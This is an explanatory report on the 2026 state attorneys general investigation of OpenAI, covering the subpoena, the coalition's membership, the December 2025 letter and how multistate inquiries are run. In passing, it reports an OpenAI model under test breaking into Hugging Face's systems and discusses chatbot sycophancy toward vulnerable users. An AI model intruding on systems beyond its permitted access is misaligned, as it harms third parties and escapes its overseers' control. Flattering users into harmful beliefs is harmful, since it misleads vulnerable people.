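# The state attorneys general's investigation of OpenAI: how it was organized and what it can compel

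## What happened in June 2026, and what a state attorney general can do

The attorneys general of a group of US states are jointly investigating how OpenAI runs its chatbot, ChatGPT, and how the chatbot affects its users. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies under that state's law. The inquiry became public on 12 June 2026, when New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on the group's behalf. Many press reports put the number of states at 42, though the states had announced nothing at that point.

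The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Its reporters had seen the subpoena, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, and they reported that James's office wanted information on advertising, user engagement and retention (getting people to use ChatGPT more and keep using it), the handling of consumer and health data, activities involving minors and older people, and company policies. The subpoena also covered deep learning models, the neural networks that ChatGPT runs on, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or safe. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, a Reuters report of the same day (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026), gave nearly the same list from an unnamed source, without sycophancy. Most of these subjects would suit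 an inquiry into a social media company, but deep learning models and sycophancy concern how OpenAI built the model and how it behaves.

OpenAI confirmed on Saturday that it had received the subpoena, as ABA Journal reported in *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, citing the New York Times. The company said that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would "engage constructively with their offices". A spokesperson had said on Friday that OpenAI was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In a longer statement to the Associated Press, quoted in Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), OpenAI cited its age-prediction software, tools for parents, ban on advertising that targets children, and safeguards that direct people in difficulty to real-world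 help. Condon emailed a dozen attorneys general that Saturday to ask about the inquiry, and none had replied when the story ran.

OpenAI's promise to engage constructively commits it to little. It can still argue that a request is too broad, ask for more time, or withhold its correspondence with its lawyers. The safeguards it listed concern children and people in distress, and have little to do with health data, retention or sycophancy, which James's office also reportedly asked about.

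The subpoena came four days after OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a public offering, which a source told Reuters could value the company at up to $1 trillion. Florida had sued OpenAI at the start of the month.

### The office and its reach

Every state has an attorney general, and in 43 states the voters elect one. The office defends the state in court, advises its agencies and enforces many kinds of statute. The most important here are state consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices.

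The nearest federal counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners the president appoints. It enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, while a state attorney general enforces one state's statute for the benefit of that state's residents and needs no federal permission to do so. Both offices act once they suspect that a company has broken the law; neither licenses chatbots or approves them before release. The commission usually cannot obtain a fine for a company's first breach of the general federal ban, but many state statutes let an attorney general seek a civil penalty (money paid to the state) for a first violation.

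The commission also opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that the states would not wait for federal action. Congress could still limit what the states do, since a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

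An official in New York can demand records from OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, because the company also does business in New York. It offers ChatGPT to people there, sells them subscriptions and collects their data, and New York's law applies to how it treats them. The constitutional rule goes back to *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Washington State to collect unemployment contributions from a shoe company with headquarters in Missouri because the company's salesmen worked in Washington. Later courts turned that reasoning into a general test, under which a company that deliberately does business in a state can be required to answer there for claims that grow out of that business.

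A company can therefore challenge the connection to the state. An example is a separate subpoena that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued to OpenAI in August 2026. It concerned a July incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Marshall's office published the document, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which lists the address of OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco and relies on a single Alabama statute. None of its 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or conduct aimed at Alabama. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* called this the obvious objection if OpenAI chose to contest the subpoena's scope.

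The objection may be weaker than it looks, because OpenAI does not build a separate model for each state. The records that bear on the safety of users in Alabama are largely the same ones that bear on users everywhere, so an attorney general can reasonably say that there is no smaller, purely local set to request. OpenAI could reply that a state's interest in its own residents does not entitle it to every record of every safety test. A judge would probably consider each request separately.

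### Unfair and deceptive practices

A practice is deceptive when a business says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead ordinary customers about something that matters to them. For example, a dealer might sell a car as accident-free, knowing that it has been in a crash. A practice is unfair, in the usual definition, when it causes customers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. A gym that keeps charging people's cards after they cancel is acting unfairly, even if it never lied to them.

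The wording of these laws varies from state to state, but lawyers call them all "UDAP statutes", for unfair and deceptive acts and practices. The legal newsletter theinnovationattorney tied the June subpoena to these statutes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The Reuters and Associated Press reports named no statute, but the subjects they reported fit the UDAP laws. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, the inquiry centers on whether OpenAI's products protect users adequately and whether the company has been open about the risks. The first is broadly a question of unfairness and the second of deception.

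A state could challenge sycophancy as either deceptive or unfair. If OpenAI described ChatGPT as a reliable source of advice while knowing that it flattered people into bad decisions, an attorney general might call the description deceptive. If the flattery hurt people who had no way to notice it, the attorney general might call the practice unfair, whatever OpenAI had said about it. The state would have to prove either claim, and would naturally look to internal documents for evidence of what the company knew.

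### Investigating, suing and prosecuting

An attorney general who opens an investigation has not yet accused the company of breaking the law. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release from Marshall's office, says the investigation "seeks to discover whether OpenAI violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. But it also refers to the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which sounds more like a conclusion. Most attorneys general have to win elections, and they often make stronger claims in press releases than their legal position supports.

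An attorney general makes a formal accusation by filing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed one against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, knowingly released a dangerous product, marketed it to children and suppressed internal safety warnings. Even a complaint is only one side's account until a court rules on it. The June subpoena stops short of a formal accusation, and OpenAI's receipt of it is no evidence that the company did anything wrong.

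Uthmeier's office is also running a criminal investigation. In a criminal case, the state seeks a conviction and punishment, and has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the state asks for money or a court order, and generally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. Florida's civil suit seeks damages and an end to the practices it describes. Florida's prosecutors opened their criminal inquiry after reading the chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. (Uthmeier's office dated the start of that inquiry to May 2026, while TRT World dated it to April.) Press reports of the June subpoena give no indication that the coalition is conducting a criminal inquiry.

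James's subpoena is an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that an attorney general issues before any lawsuit. Some states call it a civil investigative demand. Unlike with a subpoena in a lawsuit, there is no judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, no complaint limiting what is relevant, and no way for the company to request the state's documents in return. This makes it useful to an attorney general who suspects something but cannot yet prove it, and it is also why companies complain of fishing expeditions.

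The Alabama document orders OpenAI to deliver its records to the attorney general, not to a court. Marshall's chief counsel signed it, and it gave OpenAI until 14 September, about three and a half weeks from the date of issue. The Next Web noted that the document contains no contempt clause and states no penalty. It is still more than a request, but if a company refuses, the attorney general normally has to ask a judge to order compliance before the company faces any penalty.

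### The order of a joint investigation

When several attorneys general investigate one company together, the work usually runs in this order:

1. They form a group and agree on which states will direct the work. A public letter sometimes comes first. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and several competitors to demand safeguards for vulnerable users. A company can leave such a letter unanswered without breaking any law, which is not true of a subpoena.
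2. They demand documents. One or more states issue subpoenas, the company's lawyers negotiate over the scope and the timetable, and the company hands over records in batches.
3. They enforce the demand if they have to. An attorney general can file a motion to compel, which asks a court to order the company to obey, and the company can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel the subpoena or narrow it. Many investigations skip this step because the two sides compromise.
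4. They assess the evidence. State lawyers read the records, question employees under oath, consult experts and decide whether they could prove a violation.
5. They settle with the company, sue it, or close the matter. Each state makes this choice for itself, and a group that finds too little may simply stop without telling the public.

No law requires an attorney general to do all of this before suing. Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in a post on 9 April, as Fabbro reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He sued less than eight weeks later. By mid-October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, had filed their own suits, as the Associated Press reported in *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026).

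The coalition's inquiry has publicly reached the second step. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 June that it was working with the attorneys general's offices on their demand for internal documents. Since then, no court fight over the June subpoena, joint lawsuit or settlement has become public. The inquiry may well be further along, because companies usually hand over records in confidence and negotiate over them in private. Even after six months, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was cooperating or stalling.

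## Which states are in the coalition, and who leads it

No state has published a list of the coalition's members. New York belongs to it, and Colorado very probably does. Some outlets have also named California, on much weaker evidence. The figure of 42 probably comes from a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025, six months before the subpoena.

A larger group can put more pressure on OpenAI, because each attorney general enforces only one state's law and a settlement normally ends only the claims of the states that sign it. Lawyers told Business Insider, in an article that also ran as *States Launch Investigation Into ChatGPT's Impact on Young Users* (2026), that states often join together against very large companies. A joint effort costs the company more to defend, and the case can continue in one state if it falters in another.

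### New York, Colorado and California

The Wall Street Journal and Reuters established New York's role separately. Journal reporters saw the subpoena from Letitia James's office, and Méndez and Seetharaman of Reuters heard about it from their own source. James's office did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Reuters' first story, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Bloomberg which states were involved, though the company presumably knows at least some of them.

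The full text of the subpoena might not settle the question either. Political Wire, a politics site, quoted the first lines of the Journal's article, which cite "people familiar with the matter" as the source for the coalition's existence. The reporters had the subpoena, so their reliance on other sources may mean that it does not list the other states. James can issue a subpoena on New York's authority alone and does not legally have to name her partners in it.

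The New York Times is the source for Colorado's involvement. ABA Journal, citing the Times, reported that New York and Colorado were among the states leading the investigation. CyberMaterial, a security news site that links to the same Times article, wrote only that the two were participating. The Nigerian site Tech Digest gave a closely matching account and attributed the names to people who spoke anonymously because the investigation was still going on. All three accounts include Colorado, but only ABA Journal called it a leader. A lead state directs the joint work and usually deals with the company for the others, and a writer summarizing an article in a hurry could easily confuse leading with participating.

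The Journal's parent company, News Corp, licenses content to OpenAI, and the Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Neither relationship gives the newspaper involved an obvious reason to name the wrong state.

The evidence for California is weaker. Business Insider compared the OpenAI inquiry with an earlier investigation of TikTok, which led to a lawsuit by 14 states, and wrote that the attorneys general of California and New York led both. It gave no source for the part about OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs soon named the same pair, also without a source, and may have repeated Business Insider. Business Insider's writer may have known who led the TikTok case and assumed the same of the new one, or may have learned of California's role from a source the article didn't mention.

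California would be a natural member. OpenAI has its headquarters there, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over the company because they regulate nonprofits, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* explained. In September 2025 the two officials met OpenAI's legal team and then wrote to the company about their "serious concerns" for children and teenagers who use ChatGPT. In January 2026 California opened its own investigation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had produced. But California might also have less need of a coalition, because it can already summon OpenAI's lawyers to a meeting and has shown that it will investigate an AI company by itself.

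The number of subpoenas is uncertain. The Journal, Reuters and Condon of the Associated Press described a single one, which the Journal and Reuters traced to New York. CyberMaterial and Tech Digest wrote of several. Those two may have used the plural loosely, or other states may have served their own demands, as each has the power to do.

### Where the number 42 came from

At least two outlets were reporting a coalition of 42 attorneys general by Saturday 13 June, the day after the subpoena. The Turkish news agency Anadolu gave the number in a story that the Malaysian agency Bernama carried as *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), and The Next Web gave it in *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). Both stories credited the Wall Street Journal.

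The Journal's opening lines, however, don't give the coalition's size, beginning only "A coalition of state attorneys general has opened an investigation into OpenAI". Reuters summarized the Journal's article the same evening, repeating its list of subjects almost item by item, and gave no number. Bloomberg also credited the Journal and gave no number. Condon wrote of "several states", and ABA Journal, following the Times, of "several" attorneys general.

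Not all of these reporters probably knew the figure. A coalition of 42 would include most of the country, and a reporter would normally say so in the first sentence and not call it "several". Reuters had its own source inside or close to the inquiry, who apparently gave no count either.

Anadolu's story suggests how the mistake could have happened. After describing the subpoena, it turns to the December 2025 letter and, citing the Journal again, reports that "the 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI and its competitors". The next sentence calls the senders "the coalition", which is also the story's term for the states behind the subpoena. The Journal had evidently mentioned the letter as background, and someone condensing the article quickly could have confused the two groups and applied the letter's number to the subpoena.

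Other versions of the story appear rushed. The Next Web dated the Journal's story to Thursday, a day before it appeared. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* (2026) mentions a "massive coalition of 42 US state attorneys general", but the article itself, which cites the Journal, mentions only "a coalition". The headline writer may have taken the number from another outlet.

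By Monday the figure was appearing without attribution. In *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, Harvey (2026) wrote on the technology site eWeek that James had served the subpoena "on behalf of a 42-state coalition". TRT World's headline also used "42 US states". If the number does come from the letter, the word "states" is a second mistake, because four of the letter's 42 signatories do not represent states.

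No official, document or independent source has confirmed the figure of 42. Its repetition by other outlets is weak evidence, because the earliest ones all relied on one newspaper, the Journal. The Journal may have given a count further down its article that Reuters and Bloomberg left out. A coalition of that size is possible, since more than 40 attorneys general have joined forces against large companies before. If this one grew out of the group that wrote the letter, its size might be close to 42. The safest description is "a coalition of states", with 42 as an unconfirmed press figure.

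### The letter of December 2025

The letter is much better documented than the subpoena because its signatories wanted people to know about it. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, announced it on 12 December in a press release, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), which lists every signatory. Four attorneys general, two Republicans and two Democrats, led the effort: Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, JB McCuskey of West Virginia and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts.

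The attorneys general wrote to 13 companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity AI, Replika, Nomi AI, Luka, Chai AI and Character Technologies. They evidently thought the danger went beyond companion apps. Replika and Nomi AI offer chatbots as companions, friends or romantic partners, but Microsoft and Google build them into products that people use at work.

The attorneys general began their argument with deaths that they linked to conversations with chatbots. The letter described the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, and a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. It also described the deaths of a 35-year-old in Florida and a 76-year-old in New Jersey. The attorneys general accused the companies of putting children's health at risk in the race to be first, and wrote that American support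 for AI innovation did not extend to using residents "as guinea pigs".

The attorneys general asked for safety testing, clear warnings to consumers and recall procedures. Recalling a chatbot would presumably mean withdrawing a version that had turned out to be dangerous. In one respect this is easier than recalling a car or a toy, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it for everyone at once. They also asked each company to schedule a meeting with them and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, about five weeks later.

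The letter cannot compel any of this, but it warned that "developers may be held accountable for the outputs of their GenAI products", including when a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime. The Journal quoted the warning, and Anadolu repeated it. Tong added that he expected attorneys general to "remain active and engaged" on the subject in the coming year.

There is no public record of how OpenAI replied. Tong made his announcement weeks before the deadline, and Anadolu's June account of the letter mentions no answer from any of the companies. If OpenAI promised changes and did not make them, an attorney general could use the promise as evidence of deception, but making them would give OpenAI a better defence for what happened afterwards. Whatever it replied, OpenAI could hardly claim after December 2025 that it had not been warned about vulnerable users.

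The letter's 42 signatories were the attorneys general of 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Twelve states did not sign: Arizona, California, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin. Tong overstated the letter's support by calling it the consensus of "nearly every attorney general", since the two most populous states, California and Texas, did not sign.

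New York and Colorado signed the letter, so every state that the Times named as part of the June inquiry was also a signatory. If the Times is right, the coalition and the signatories could be the same group. But they cannot be the same if Business Insider is right that California helps lead the inquiry, because California did not sign. An outlet that reports both that California is a leader and that the coalition consists of the 42 signatories must be wrong about one of them.

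The leadership also suggests that the letter and the investigation came from two different groups, though this is weaker evidence. None of the letter's four organizers appears in the June reports as a leader of the investigation. If the same group had moved from writing letters to demanding documents, at least one of the four would probably appear in that role. But states do change roles between projects, and the press has named very few of the coalition's members.

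Signing a letter also takes an attorney general little effort, while an investigation takes lawyers and money and can last for years. Some of the 42 would probably have stayed out of the investigation, especially those with plans of their own. Florida, for example, signed the letter but was already suing OpenAI by the time James sent the subpoena.

### The public record since June

Neither side appears to have commented publicly on the coalition's members or progress since OpenAI confirmed the subpoena in mid-June. No attorney general seems to have issued a press release about joining the inquiry, although the offices that signed the December letter quickly announced that they had. The silence is probably deliberate, since Reuters' source declined to be named when discussing an investigation the states had not announced.

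Several attorneys general have acted publicly against OpenAI without saying whether they belong to the coalition. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in August over the Hugging Face break-in. His office presented it as the next step after a letter that a group of states had sent OpenAI earlier that month. The announcement does not mention the June inquiry. Pennsylvania also joined the August letter, and its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accused the company of possible violations of state and federal law. Both states had signed the December letter.

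Marshall's silence is weak evidence that Alabama stayed out of the June coalition. A member might well have mentioned an investigation already under way, but it might also have promised the other states not to discuss it. Alabama's subpoena concerns a security incident in July, after James had sent her subpoena, so Marshall could have had reason to issue a new one even if Alabama was a member.

The October lawsuits also make it unclear which states are in the coalition. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reports that the eight states that sued accuse OpenAI of breaking their consumer-protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that Iowa and Arizona are among the eight. West Virginia, whose attorney general had helped organize the December letter, also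 sued. Iowa and West Virginia had signed that letter, but Arizona had not. Each of the eight may have left the coalition to sue, may still be sharing information with it, or may never have joined. If all 42 signatories belonged to the coalition, at least four of them (Alabama, Florida, Iowa and West Virginia) have also been pursuing OpenAI on their own. State law allows that, but it would make the coalition looser than the headlines implied.

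OpenAI's disclosures to investors could also reveal the coalition's members. The company filed confidentially for a public offering before James sent the subpoena, so the first version of the filing could not have described the subpoena. A confidential filing goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market. The public cannot read it until the company publishes it, which must happen at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the shares to investors. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI would need to disclose the inquiry in its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential investors.

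A prospectus has to cover legal proceedings that matter to the business, including any that the company knows a government authority is planning, so an OpenAI prospectus would probably have to disclose a joint investigation of its main product. But the rules do not require it to name the states, and companies often write only that "a number of" attorneys general have asked for information. So far, no investor document from OpenAI has made the states' names public.

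Some attorneys general were already interested in what OpenAI tells investors. In May 2026, a group that included Montana's Austin Knudsen asked the SEC to examine the company's planned offering, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* reported. They worried that state pension funds might become "forced buyers" of the shares once index funds and other pooled investments included them. That request has no known connection with the June subpoena. Within a year, overlapping groups of attorneys general had written to OpenAI about chatbot safety, to the SEC about the offering, and to OpenAI again about a break-in. Signing one of these letters therefore doesn't reliably show that an attorney general belongs to the investigation.

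### Confirmed, reported and unknown

| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI received a subpoena on 12 June 2026 | Confirmed | OpenAI's statement, in ABA Journal |
| New York sent it | Reported, with strong support | The Wall Street Journal saw the document; Méndez and Seetharaman had a separate source |
| Colorado is a member | Reported, with good support | The New York Times, as retold by ABA Journal, CyberMaterial and probably Tech Digest |
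| Colorado is a lead state | Reported | ABA Journal, citing the Times |
| California is a lead state | Reported, with weak support | Business Insider and ConsumerAffairs, neither with a source |
| The coalition has 42 members | Reported, and probably a mix-up with the December 2025 letter | Bernama and The Next Web, both crediting the Journal |
| 42 attorneys general signed the December 2025 letter, including New York's and Colorado's but not California's | Confirmed | The list of signatories from the Connecticut Attorney General |
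| The other members, and whether any have left | Unknown | OpenAI declined to name the states to Bloomberg |
| Whether other states sent subpoenas of their own in June | Unknown | Press accounts differ |
| How OpenAI answered the December 2025 letter | Unknown | No public reply |
| What OpenAI has handed over since June | Unknown | No public statement from either side |

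## How states run an investigation together

No statute sets out how a multistate investigation works. At a conference in December 2022, a panel of attorneys general and senior staff described one as two or more states voluntarily working together on a matter of common interest. They said several times that any state can leave whenever it likes, according to *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, an account of the session by the law firm Kelley Drye.

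Little is on record about how the OpenAI coalition works. Committees, written agreements and shared costs are standard in large joint inquiries, but neither the states nor OpenAI has confirmed any of them in this one.

### From a phone call to a working group

Most joint investigations start among staff lawyers. Assistant attorneys general compare notes on weekly calls and at conferences, according to Troutman's *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide by lawyers who defend companies. A run of complaints, a whistleblower or a prominent news story then gives them a reason to act together. Other investigations begin in a single state, whose lawyers find that a practice affects customers nationwide and invite other offices to join.

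States often read complaints, study the company's advertising and pose as customers to test the product before they send a subpoena. Testing a chatbot costs almost nothing because an investigator can open an account, claim to be 14 and save the answers. James's staff may have done this before June, though nobody has reported it.

A teaching exercise by the law professor Peter Brann, published in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, shows why a state might ask for help. In the exercise, New Hampshire's two-person consumer division has obtained documents suggesting that a large online retailer sells its customers' personal information. The division can't afford to review all the documents, rarely tries cases, and faces an aggressive lawyer from a large firm.

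The state that starts an inquiry often proposes a working group and offers to chair it, according to Dishman's *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (2020). Larger inquiries may have an executive committee, a small group of states that directs the work. States generally volunteer, and experience counts. New York has led joint actions twice as often as the next most active state, according to a count by the political scientist Paul Nolette that Dishman cites, so its role in the OpenAI inquiry is no surprise. California is also among Nolette's ten most frequent leaders. Colorado isn't, but it was one of 14 states on the executive committee behind a $25 billion settlement with mortgage companies in 2012.

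The leaders organize the document review, negotiate with the company and generally file the first lawsuits. They also send proposed settlement terms to the other states, including some that had not yet taken part. Other members may lend staff, share costs and join regular calls about strategy. Some only sign on at the end and still receive a share of the money. Even if 42 attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, only a few offices may be reading its records.

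### What the National Association of Attorneys General does

The 56 attorneys general of the states and territories belong to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). People often use "NAAG" to mean any group of attorneys general acting together, but lawyers at Kelley Drye who are former assistant attorneys general call this a misnomer. The association runs conferences and training and manages several funds. NAAG says on its website that it is not a party to any lawsuit or settlement, and the 2022 panel said that it plays no part in deciding whom the states investigate or how they resolve a case.

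At least 36 attorneys general from both parties must approve before NAAG endorses legislation. An investigation needs no such vote, so the rule doesn't indicate how large the OpenAI coalition is.

The main practical contribution of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) to an investigation can be money. NAAG administers funds from which bipartisan groups of attorneys general award grants, and much of the money came from earlier settlements. For example, McKinsey, a consulting firm, settled with the states in 2021 over its role in the opioid crisis, and $15 million of the settlement went to NAAG. Of that, $7 million repaid a fund that had given grants for opioid investigations, and about $215,000 reimbursed states for documented costs of investigating McKinsey. The rest was for a public online archive of opioid industry documents.

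Business groups dislike this arrangement. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against companies, accused NAAG of promoting "entrepreneurial litigation" against whole industries (ATRA, 2022). NAAG replies that it gives no funding or support to mass tort litigation, meaning suits over injuries to large numbers of people. Its grants did pay for opioid investigations, but attorneys general bring such cases for the public and not for individual clients, so the denial doesn't cover them. Several attorneys general had left the association by the end of 2022, and it now alternates its presidency between the parties. Nothing public connects NAAG to the OpenAI inquiry.

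### Why each state acts under its own law

A coalition of attorneys general cannot issue a subpoena, file a lawsuit or sign a settlement, because it has no legal existence apart from its members. James issued her subpoena under New York law, so Colorado could not enforce it if OpenAI refused to comply. Each state also settles separately, so if 40 attorneys general settle with a company, there are 40 settlement agreements, as NAAG explains in its guidance on working together.

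The states can get the same records in two ways. Each office can send its own subpoena, which gives it a right to the documents but burdens everyone with duplicates, or one state can collect the records and share them with the others. *Letter Agreement Between a Group of Investigating States and a Producing Party*, a model contract for merger cases, takes the second approach. The company delivers everything to one "liaison state", and the other states get access on agreed terms.

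A state may share the records it collects with other states only if its own statute allows it or the company consents, and state laws differ on this. A company will often consent, since producing records once is cheaper than producing them 42 times. But its lawyers have reason to hesitate, because sharing documents with more agencies may prompt investigations of unrelated matters, as the legal handbook chapter *Confidentiality Issues* warns.

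### The agreements

States usually begin a joint investigation by signing a common-interest agreement, in which their offices state that they share a legal interest and promise to keep each other's material confidential. Lawyers can normally keep their notes and legal theories from an opponent, but without such an agreement they may lose that protection by showing them to another state's lawyers. The Washington Times (2016) reported that a spokesman for New York's previous elected attorney general called these agreements a "routine practice during a multistate investigation".

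These contracts seldom become public, but one from an unrelated matter has. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *Common Interest Agreement* of February 2025 names 14 states and an advocacy group that were considering legal action over the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting effort. Its main terms are short:

- A party may show shared material to its own staff and experts, and to the other parties. Anyone else needs the consent of all of them.
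- A party may use the material for law enforcement, including at trial, unless that would endanger a legal privilege or conflict with a court order, the law or another agreement.
- A party that receives a public-records request for the material must tell the others immediately.
- No party has to share anything.
- A party can leave on 30 days' written notice but must go on protecting what it has already received.

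Courts have been fairly receptive to such arrangements. Minnesota's highest court recognized the common-interest doctrine in 2022 (Welle, *Common-Interest Doctrine and Attorney-Client Privilege for Public Attorneys Confirmed*, 2022). In *Energy Policy Advocates v. Attorney General's Office* (2023), the Vermont Supreme Court let Vermont withhold its messages with other attorneys general's offices from a public-records request. The court relied on the protection for lawyers' work in anticipation of a lawsuit, and held that it applies even if nobody has sued yet.

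The company needs a separate agreement, because it is not a party to the states' contract. A standard form, *Form Confidentiality Letter Agreement Between Investigating State and a Producing Party*, covers documents that the company "asserts are confidential", so the company first decides what to protect. The company will usually also want notice before a state discloses anything. The 2022 panel listed long negotiations over confidentiality among the reasons joint investigations are slow. OpenAI has more reason than most companies to bargain hard, since its records could interest competitors, private plaintiffs and buyers of its shares.

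Many states limit how long an attorney general has to sue, and a long investigation can use up that time. A tolling agreement pauses the time limit. Suppose a state has three years to sue over something OpenAI did in May 2024, which gives it until May 2027. If OpenAI signed a one-year tolling agreement in November 2026, the time limit would pause with six months left and resume in November 2027, so the state could sue until May 2028.

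A tolling agreement would also benefit OpenAI. Without one, a state might have to file a public lawsuit before its lawyers had finished reading the evidence, just to keep its claim from expiring. Claims and time limits differ from state to state, and some states have no limit for certain claims, so a tolling agreement has to identify the states it covers. No such agreement is public, but if OpenAI has signed one, it probably knows most of the coalition's members.

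The states also have to divide their costs, which include experts, travel and software for searching millions of pages. The lead states normally do most of the work and expect to recover some of their expenses from a settlement, which can cause resentment. Panelists at a 2024 NAAG conference said that executive committees sometimes divide settlement money in ways that are unfair to the other states, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Attorney General Perspectives On Improving The Multistate Investigation Process* (2024).

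### Following one document

Suppose OpenAI gives New York an internal memo in which a researcher warns that a planned update makes ChatGPT agree with users who describe delusions. (The memo is invented, and the terms follow the published models, since the coalition's own are unknown.)

James's staff and their experts can read the memo at once. Colorado's lawyers can read it if Colorado has signed the states' agreement and either New York's law or OpenAI's consent permits sharing. A state outside the group, or a lawyer for a family suing OpenAI, can read it only if OpenAI and the states agree. New York could also keep the memo to itself for a while, because agreements like New Mexico's don't require anyone to share.

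A journalist might then request the memo under New York's Freedom of Information Law. James's office could refuse if releasing it would interfere with the investigation, and could also withhold trade secrets. The interference argument weakens once the investigation ends. A promise of confidentiality to OpenAI would not by itself justify a refusal, because a government office generally can't waive the public's rights under a records law. The Vermont decision wouldn't help much either, since it protects what the states' lawyers write to each other, and OpenAI wrote the memo.

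Each state that receives a copy of the memo holds it under its own public records law, so a state with a more open law could have to release it even if the others could withhold it. Troutman warns companies that these laws vary widely and advises them to assume that part of the record will eventually become public. *OAG 2016-103* (DC government, 2018) summarizes a case in which the District of Columbia attorney general's office withheld documents from outside the District as if they were messages between government agencies. The decision rejected that argument because the documents were not based on a common interest in litigation.

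The states' agreement is easier to obtain than the memo. In the Vermont case, the trial court ordered the attorney general to hand over seven common-interest agreements, reasoning that they revealed little about anyone's legal position. New York's attorney general refused to release agreements about climate investigations, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld an order that the office pay the requester's legal costs, according to the Climate Litigation Database. A journalist who wants to know which states are investigating OpenAI could ask several offices for their common-interest agreement, which would list the parties. An office might still answer that disclosure would harm an active investigation.

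Finally, suppose Arizona, which sued OpenAI in October, wants to use the memo in its case. If Arizona belongs to the coalition, wording like New Mexico's would let it do so unless the confidentiality terms with OpenAI forbade it. Those terms might require Arizona to warn OpenAI first and ask the judge to seal the memo. If Arizona is not a member, it has to get its own copy through its lawsuit. Even a member might prefer to get the memo that way, because it could then use it under the court's rules without needing New York's permission. Knowing that the memo exists would make it much easier to request.

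### How coalitions go wrong

A large group adds pressure on the company, but it can also offer a single settlement that ends most of the states' claims at once. Companies sometimes ask for more states to join for that reason. But a larger group has more people who must agree. The 2022 panel blamed delays on disputes among the states, differences between state laws, and companies' tactics.

O.H. Skinner, a former senior official in Arizona's attorney general's office, thinks the system itself is at fault. In *Fixing Public Consumer Protection Enforcement* (2022), he noted that a joint settlement with Ford in 2022 covered vehicles from model years 2011 to 2014. He argued that states spend years pursuing slightly larger penalties while consumers get nothing. Attorneys general at the 2024 conference agreed that joint investigations could move faster, but said that complex cases need several layers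 of review. Delay is a particular problem with chatbots because OpenAI may have retired the model in question long before the states finish.

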